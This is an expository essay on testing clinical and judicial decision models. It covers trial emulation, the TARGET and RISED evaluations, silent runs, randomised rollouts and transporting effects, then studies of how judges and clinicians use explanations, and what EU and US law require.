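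Some trial designs were hard to copy with claims data. Three diabetes trials compared a drug with a placebo, which nobody takes in ordinary care. The researchers used people on much cheaper drugs in place of the placebo group, but claims data don't measure wealth well, so any difference in wealth between the groups was hard to adjust for. In one of these emulations, adjustment moved the hazard ratio from 0.65 to 0.81, while the trial found 1.00. In the lung disease trial, patients had to stop their existing treatment on entry, which may have made some of them worse. The claims data contained no equivalent group, so the trial and the emulation measured different effects. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that such differences are hard to separate from confounding and chance.

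The two unfinished trials provided a fairer test, because the researchers produced their estimates before anyone outside the trials knew the results. They estimated hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials later found 0.98 and 1.28. Almost all the other emulations in the 2026 review came after the trial was published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Analysts may have left failed emulations unpublished. Wang and colleagues also cite an older comparison, which found that 16 observational results published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated treatment effects on mortality.

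A hospital choosing a treatment needs an accurate estimate of that treatment's effect, but emulations can be right on average and still wrong about a particular treatment. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 reviews, found no significant average difference between observational studies and trials, but considerable variation from one study to the next.

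A successful emulation shows that the data and method can recover at least one known answer. This makes it more reasonable to use the same design for patients the trial excluded, though their treatment may depend on different confounders. A successful emulation is much weaker evidence for a rule that adjusts doses every four hours, because most of the emulations compared people starting one drug with people starting another. Wang and colleagues also excluded behavioural, educational, financial and policy interventions, so their review can't show how well emulation would work for bail or child protection.

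### The TARGET guideline

An emulation can fail because of its design even when the records contain all the necessary data. Suppose 100 patients enter hospital and 20 die in the first two days. On the third day, doctors give a useless drug to 40 of the 80 survivors, and four people in each group later die. An analyst who compares everyone who received the drug with everyone who didn't finds death rates of 4/40 = 10% and 24/60 = 40%. The drug looks effective because patients had to survive two days to receive it. Starting the comparison on the third day for both groups gives 10% in each. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias.

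*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford et al., 2025) introduced TARGET, a 21-item checklist that helps readers spot such errors. Researchers first describe the trial they would ideally have run, called the target trial. They specify who could enter, what treatments it would compare, how it would assign them, and when follow-up would start and end. They also define the outcomes, the effect of interest, the assumptions and the analysis. They then explain how they reproduced each of these elements from the records.

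The checklist also covers results. Researchers report how many people they excluded, how much data was missing, and the effect in absolute and relative terms where applicable. They repeat the analysis with different choices to see whether the answer changes, and may include negative controls. In *Raising the bar for causal inference*, Lumbard (2025) announced that the journal *PLOS Medicine* would ask new submissions of this kind to follow TARGET.

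Cashin and colleagues didn't design TARGET to measure a study's quality. Researchers can complete every item on the checklist and still leave out the most important confounder, although readers should find the omission easier to notice. The checklist also isn't designed specifically for studies that use differences between doctors or judges, which need additional assumptions.

### Testing the model before anyone acts on it

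A hospital should also test the software that will apply the rule. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that a model should pass before a live study. The table gives one test from each of the five parts that give RISED its name.

| Part | Test | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of decisions that change when staff record the same facts differently, for example in other units | Below 5% |
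| Inclusivity | Difference in AUC between the best and worst demographic groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that change when the decision threshold moves | At most 10% |
| Equity | Rank correlation between scores and an independent measure of need | At least 0.70 |
| Deployability | Time to score a batch of patients | At most half a second |

For the main statistical tests, a model passes if the whole 95% interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The equity result can't block deployment because it depends on how the hospital measures need.

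When Bellibatlu and colleagues slightly altered the inputs in one test on 99,492 hospital records of patients with diabetes, only 0.04% of decisions changed. But the AUC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups, and moving the threshold changed up to 49.1% of decisions, two problems that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

However, the sensitivity test seems poorly designed. By default, it tries thresholds from 10% to 90%, so a useful model can fail because it gives different patients very different scores, and a useless model that gives everybody a 5% risk would pass. As Bellibatlu and colleagues say, the default limits are starting points, and users should adjust them.

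None of the five parts measures the effect of acting on a prediction. The pneumonia model's scores could be stable, fast to compute, and equally accurate for men and women, and a hospital that acted on them would still send home patients with asthma.

### Silent runs

In a silent run, or shadow mode, the model processes live cases but the staff making decisions don't see its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this step because live data reflect the actual mix of patients, differences in how hospitals acquire images, and the way staff work. A silent run can also expose a model that depends on laboratory results before they are available, a weakness that Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in the AI Clinician.

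A British health service evaluation used this approach for a system that detects abnormalities on chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the evaluators reviewed the system's output afterwards and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare a safety case.

Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a failure that a silent run might have caught. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. A hospital could have measured both rates before showing doctors any alerts. Epic later revised the model.

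A silent run tests the software better than an emulation, but it provides less evidence about the effect of a decision. The invented hospital's proposed rule would change the care of 220 in every 1,000 patients. A silent run could confirm that number, and the hospital could then ask doctors why they had chosen differently. They might have been avoiding the treatment in frail patients, for example. But all 220 would still receive their usual care, so nobody would learn how they would have fared under the rule. Similarly, a silent run in a court would not supply the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

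*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one that matters. This can indicate sooner whether the model still works on live cases, but the earlier outcome also occurs under current practice.

### Staged and randomised rollouts

A rule's effect can be observed only once the rule changes somebody's care. If a hospital introduces it everywhere on the same day, a later fall in deaths might come from a milder flu season. A staged rollout can avoid this problem by introducing the rule in one ward at a time, in random order, so that analysts can compare wards using the rule with wards still waiting in the same months. The analysis still has to account for changes over time, because more wards use the rule in the later months.

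The hospital can instead randomise individual patients or doctors. A clear benefit in a well-run trial is unlikely to be due to confounding, even by factors that nobody thought to record. The trial's result also includes the effect of how people respond to the recommendations, as the Dane County trial's did with its judge. Zhao recommends specifying in advance when clinicians may override the rule and how the analysis will treat those cases.

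A trial can miss rare harms, and its result may no longer hold as patients and staff change. Doctors may also apply what they learn from the recommendations to patients in the comparison group, which would make the rule look less effective than it is.

### Carrying an effect to another place

Suppose a trial in the invented hospital confirms that treatment lowers severe patients' risk of death by 20 percentage points and doesn't affect mild patients. Since 40% of the patients are severe, treating everyone instead of nobody lowers the overall death rate by 8 points. At a second hospital, only 10% are severe. Carrying an effect from one population to another is called transport, and the formula is

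effect in the new place = Σ effect(z) × P(z | new place), summed over z

where effect(z) comes from the trial and z is a kind of patient. For the second hospital, the answer is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 points. An analyst can get the same answer by giving each trial patient the weight

w(z) = P(z | new place) / P(z | trial)

which is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for severe patients and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for mild ones.

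This works only if the effect for each kind of patient is the same in both hospitals. The analyst must therefore have recorded every characteristic that changes the effect and is more common in one hospital than the other. The treatment must also be the same in both, and the trial must have included every kind of patient at the second hospital.

Different baseline risks can make the first condition ambiguous. Suppose 30% of untreated severe patients die at the second hospital, compared with 50% in the trial. If treatment always removes 20 percentage points of risk, it lowers their death rate to 10%. If it always removes two fifths of the risk, it lowers the rate to 18%. The trial result is consistent with both assumptions, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the treatment works or evidence from other hospitals.

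Reweighting can also greatly reduce the information the data provide. Wang and colleagues describe two studies of American veterans and Medicare patients, 98.8% of whom were men, compared with 66% in the original trial. The results differed from the trial's by more than chance would easily explain. To match the trial's mix of men and women, each woman would have to count as about 28 women, and 1,000 patients would provide about as much information as 100 unweighted patients.

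In court, the effect of a risk score depends on the judge as well as the defendant. An analyst could reweight the Dane County defendants to resemble those in another county, but this wouldn't account for differences between the judges.

### How much evidence a change needs

Zhao arranges the evidence for reinforcement learning in healthcare as a ladder with six rungs.

1. Formulation: check that the decision problem and its goals make clinical sense.
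2. Identification: check whether the records can support the comparison.
3. Estimation: estimate the rule's value and the uncertainty.
4. Stress testing: look for plausible changes that would make the rule fail.
5. Prospective study: test the rule in live use, starting with a silent run.
6. Lifecycle: keep checking after adoption.

Zhao thinks the field has many learned rules but little evidence from using them. Intensive care studies commonly learn a rule from one or two databases and never test it on new patients. Studies of phone messages randomise more often, but usually measure a short-term response instead of lasting health. Studies of staffing and scheduling can use detailed simulators, but these may leave out how organisations adapt. Zhao bases this judgement on a selective review, not a count of all studies, but it fits the sepsis and stroke research. Zhao recommends that every study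 state the highest rung it has reached.

Requiring a trial for every change would be too slow and expensive, and delaying a rule that works causes harm. If the proposed rule really lowers the invented hospital's death rate from 17% to 15%, 20 of every 1,000 patients treated during the delay die unnecessarily.

But a trial can be much faster if it concentrates on the decisions that the rule would change. Randomising every patient in the invented hospital would require about 10,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Suppose instead that doctors first record what they intend to do, and the trial randomises only patients for whom the rule would lead to a different decision. These patients' death rate is 25.5% under current care and 16.4% under the rule, so the trial needs only about 620 of them. The hospital would find that many among its next 2,800 patients.

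The evidence required should also depend on the risk. Zhao accepts cautious learning during live use for a cheap message that people can ignore, but thinks a drug or device may require prior evidence and close oversight. The same applies to updates. If a new version changes the recommendation for two in every 1,000 patients, it can't add more than two deaths per 1,000, and doctors can review those cases individually. If it changes the recommendation for 200, the hospital has a new rule that the old trial provides little evidence about.

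## How decision makers use explanations and what the law requires

In most hospitals and courts, a person sees the model's output and makes the final decision. Experiments with judges and clinicians provide only limited evidence that explanations help them follow good advice and reject bad advice, as developers and regulators often hope.

### Judges who saw counterfactual explanations

For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues recruited eight sitting judges from two American states. The judges had an average of 16.4 years' experience in the role, and all worked in districts that use the PSA, the risk score from the Dane County trial. Each judge thought aloud while reading invented cases modelled on real ones from a county in Iowa. For each case, the judge saw the charge, the defendant's risk factors and a recommendation on a six-step scale,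 and then made a decision.

Next, the judge saw a counterfactual explanation and could revise the decision. One box in the explanation listed single changes to the defendant's risk factors that would have made the recommendation more lenient, and another listed single changes that would have made it stricter.

At first, the judges thought these changes had really happened. Some asked which box to use, since the same defendant couldn't have both a better and a worse record. When a box mentioned a pending charge that didn't exist, they asked what the charge was. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them, because nothing about the defendant had changed.

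Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of these judges could then explain what a counterfactual explanation was, but they still didn't use it to assess the score. One of the eight judges saw a possible use. If a single factor moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would ask why the PSA was so sensitive and might ask the lawyers at a hearing for more information about that factor.

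The researchers suspect that legal training explains the confusion. Judges often ask counterfactual questions about what someone did, such as whether a person would have been injured if the defendant had been more careful. But the explanations were about how a scoring system works.

The judges' reaction was partly reasonable. They had to decide whether to release a particular defendant, and a different recommendation for someone with a different record isn't direct evidence of what that defendant will do. The explanation could still have shown them that a recommendation was borderline. If a 22-year-old defendant would have received a milder recommendation at 23, a judge has good reason to give the original recommendation less weight.

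A study of eight judges reading hypothetical cases can't show how common these reactions are. But in a real court, the misunderstanding could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction that appeared only in the explanation.

### Clinicians who saw a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger test, a randomised trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in 2023. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

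The researchers then showed the clinicians predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased ones. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

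| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps may have reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less. Even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

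Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but a doctor can't tell from a bright patch over the collarbone that the model is estimating age. A counterfactual explanation might have made the fault more obvious by showing that the model would have changed its diagnosis if the patient had been 75. The trial didn't test counterfactual explanations, and the judges' reactions are a reason to test them before relying on them.

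### Later studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly agree with the trial. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant, and may be partly because the neurosurgeons were seeing the same scan again.

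*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language helped slightly, raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% interval 0% to 33%). Accuracy rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two comparisons behind this result. The explanations didn't measurably reduce people's ability to override bad advice, but breaking the advice into its component parts did.

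*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study also compared answers whose cited sources the physicians judged supportive with answers that lacked such support.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
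|---|---|---|
| Physicians who were wrong adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians who were right resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

The physicians were therefore more likely to accept both good and bad advice when they judged that a citation supported it. Some may have rated a citation as supportive because they already found the advice convincing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the citations caused.

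It isn't clear whether expertise protects people from bad AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) discusses dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made lay people rely too much on AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a study of ten clinicians, those with more experience agreed with the model more often. On average, the clinicians agreed with it 86% of the time, which the researchers thought was too much. However, the cases the model got wrong were harder, so some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without it.

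Clinicians' own opinions aren't a reliable guide to how AI advice and explanations affect their decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they distrusted AI advice but still followed it. It also cites a radiology study in which the format of an explanation changed how much doctors relied on the AI, largely without their noticing.

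People may also skip an explanation when they most need it. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open the explanation only when the model disagreed with their own judgement. If a doctor who works this way makes the same mistake as a biased model, they will not open the explanation that could show the bias.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a literature review, found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations did. A hospital should therefore check a model for biased predictions before deploying it, rather than rely on busy clinicians to spot them.

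### Explanations in public agencies

A public agency might use explanations to find faults in a model or to persuade managers to adopt it. Front-line workers might use them to decide whether to act on a prediction and what kind of help to offer. People affected by a decision might use explanations to challenge it or get a better one.

Most user studies have tested whether explanations help someone decide whether to accept a prediction. Many used simplified tasks or online volunteers, so they are weak evidence of how a caseworker would behave. There is much less evidence on whether explanations help public agencies choose what to do.

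Choosing an intervention is the hardest use of an explanation to justify without a causal model. Suppose a school's model predicts that a student won't graduate, and the explanation highlights absences. The student may be missing classes because of illness, bullying or the lack of a bus. An attendance officer could use the explanation as a reason to ask why, but it doesn't show which kind of help would work. Finding faults is a more realistic use, because an expert can recognise an implausible pattern and investigate it, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia model.

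### Why causal machine learning is hard to inspect

To find out what kind of help would work, officials can estimate its effect directly, but the methods can be even harder to inspect than a predictive model. *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) examines one such method, the causal forest, which estimates how the effect of an action differs between people.

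1. One model estimates each person's probability of receiving the action, and another predicts the outcome.
2. A large collection of decision trees groups people for whom the action seems to have similar effects.
3. To estimate the effect for someone with features x, the method averages scores from everyone in the data, giving more weight to people who often fall into the same group as x.

The estimate is

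τ̂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) Γ̂ᵢ

where wᵢ(x) is the weight on person i and Γ̂ᵢ is a doubly robust score, calculated from that person's outcome and the first two models. These scores mean little individually. In the second invented hospital, doctors treated 75% of severe patients, and treatment lowered their risk of death from 50% to 30%. For untreated severe patients, the scores in percentage points are

died: −20 − (100 − 50) / 0.25 = −220

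survived: −20 − (0 − 50) / 0.25 = +180

No treatment can change a person's risk by more than 100 percentage points. The scores make sense only as an average, and their average over all 400 severe patients is −20, which is correct. An official therefore can't check the estimate by looking at a few individual cases, and there is no test set of true effects to check it against.

Rehill and Biddle distinguish two reasons for wanting transparency. The first is usability: transparency helps analysts and officials understand the causes at work and find mistakes, such as adjusting for a variable they should have left out. The second is accountability: it allows people subject to a public policy to examine and criticise the analysis behind it. Because these models usually inform officials instead of making decisions automatically, accountability also requires explaining how officials used the results.

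In a case study on raising the school leaving age in Australia, Rehill and Biddle found that existing tools for explaining predictive models worked poorly on a causal forest. Replacing the forest with a model simple enough to read increased the error unacceptably. They conclude that causal machine learning needs new tools. They say that until these exist, users have to decide whether better estimates are worth the loss of transparency.

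Even with better tools, someone would still have to check the assumptions. Suppose an analyst trains a causal forest on the version of the hospital's records that omits frailty and in which the treatment is useless. SHAP could correctly show that severity accounts for the forest's estimated benefit. Although the treatment does nothing, an official might find that explanation convincing because it seems natural for sicker patients to benefit more.

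### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

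The court ruled that the agency had to explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it had actually used to turn the customer's data into a credit profile. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far changes in their personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

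This suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation of the model. The bank in the earlier loan example could follow the suggestion by telling the applicant that a salary of $100,000 would have been enough. The bank wouldn't have to work out whether a smaller raise would also have been enough, or whether a raise would make him more likely to repay. The ruling helps people understand and challenge a decision, but acting on the resulting explanation may not be the best way to change the decision.

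The GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, although a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. It applies to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, apart from critical infrastructure, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

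Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a welfare agency that used a fraud score would have to explain more than the score. If a caseworker had overruled it, her reasons would probably be among the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the agency to explain what would have changed the result, or to show that its decisions do any good. It covers emergency triage systems but leaves out many diagnostic tools, because the Act classifies most AI medical devices as high-risk under separate provisions.

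The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027, including developers' duty to give organisations the information they need to interpret a system's output. Until then, people may get little practical use from the right in Article 86, and may do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

### What American rules require

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 86. In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards and train its operators. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate.

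These rules focus more on how well a system works in practice than on explaining individual decisions. That focus is sensible given the evidence from clinicians, but someone who doesn't know why an agency refused a benefit may find it hard to write an appeal. The memorandum also doesn't cover state courts or county agencies, so it doesn't apply to most bail decisions or to child protection in Allegheny County.

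The Food and Drug Administration has relied partly on explanations in regulating medical AI. According to the University of Michigan, the agency has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray model in the trial wouldn't have qualified. But the trial still gives reason to doubt that clinicians will find a model's errors just because they can review its logic.

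Manufacturers of regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, along with certain malfunctions. This reporting works best when a failure is easy to notice. A model that causes doctors to err in 11 more cases out of every 100 may never produce an incident that anyone traces to it. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers to plan how to monitor an AI device's performance after release. But such monitoring can miss a self-fulfilling prophecy unless hospitals also record which treatments patients received.

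### Whether developers can write useful explanations

Rules that require explanations also depend on the people who write the explanations. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students, most with experience in software or data science, to write explanations for a device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The students had to explain the device to its users and individual results to patients.

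In Nahar and colleagues' first experiment, 124 students received different versions of a policy on explanations, with no penalty for ignoring it. The length and stated purpose of the policy made little difference. In the second, the researchers graded 70 other students on whether they complied. Compliance improved, but only 47% described how to report misuse or harm, and only 20% stated which personal data the device used. The researchers judged that people without expertise in machine learning would not understand 88% of the solutions across both experiments.

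In the first experiment, almost every explanation of an individual result highlighted parts of the eye image, often without guidance on how to interpret the highlighting. One of the better explanations gave a patient the finding, a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and advice to see a specialist immediately. Patients need to know what the result means for their health and what to do next, which they can learn without knowing how the model processed the image.

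The students had no access to doctors or patients, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on the intended readers. Companies with more resources might do better, but an agency that enforces a duty to explain should at least ask developers to show that ordinary users understood the explanation.

### Explaining a decision or justifying a system

Even a clear explanation of one decision does not justify the system that made it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should instead justify the whole system to the public. Officials would have to defend its goals, how well it meets them, which errors they consider acceptable, and who gains or loses from its use. The public could then judge these choices by political as well as legal standards.

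Pamuk's clearest example is the algorithm that the UK government used to assign school grades after it cancelled exams because of the pandemic. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. One of these students might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that a higher rank would have meant a better grade, but not that officials had designed the system to limit grade inflation and preserve the past distribution of grades. Once the government explained these choices, people could see who was responsible, and after public protests two senior officials resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm was legal.

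Publishing technical details doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Allegheny County released a lot of information about its child protection score and commissioned outside evaluations, but experts still disagree about whether the score increases racial disparities. Pamuk thinks this openness has mainly helped people with technical training, and that county officials still need to defend their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that affected families can reach.

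She also worries that individual explanations can give the state more power over people. If an agency told parents that moving house or entering treatment would lower their risk score, the parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Complying could also lower the score without making the child any safer.

One argument for individual explanations is that they help people plan their lives. Someone who knows why an agency refused a permit, and what would change the decision, can work towards a better result or decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactual explanations help people plan in this way, but she objects that they also make people dependent on a system they can't question.

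Individual explanations are also better for finding mistakes in a particular case. If a clerk enters someone else's conviction in a defendant's record, an explanation that lists the conviction might reveal the error, but even a good justification of the risk score won't. The defendant needs that explanation before the next hearing and can't wait for a public debate about the score. System-level justification also requires an attentive public and some way to hold officials accountable, as Pamuk acknowledges, but a small or unpopular group may have neither.

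The two kinds of explanation therefore serve different purposes, and an agency should usually provide both. Justifying a system also involves causal claims that the agency has to support. If a county defends its score by claiming that it makes children safer, the county has to estimate how the same children would have fared under its old way of screening reports. It cannot test that claim by examining the model's weights or explaining one family's score.
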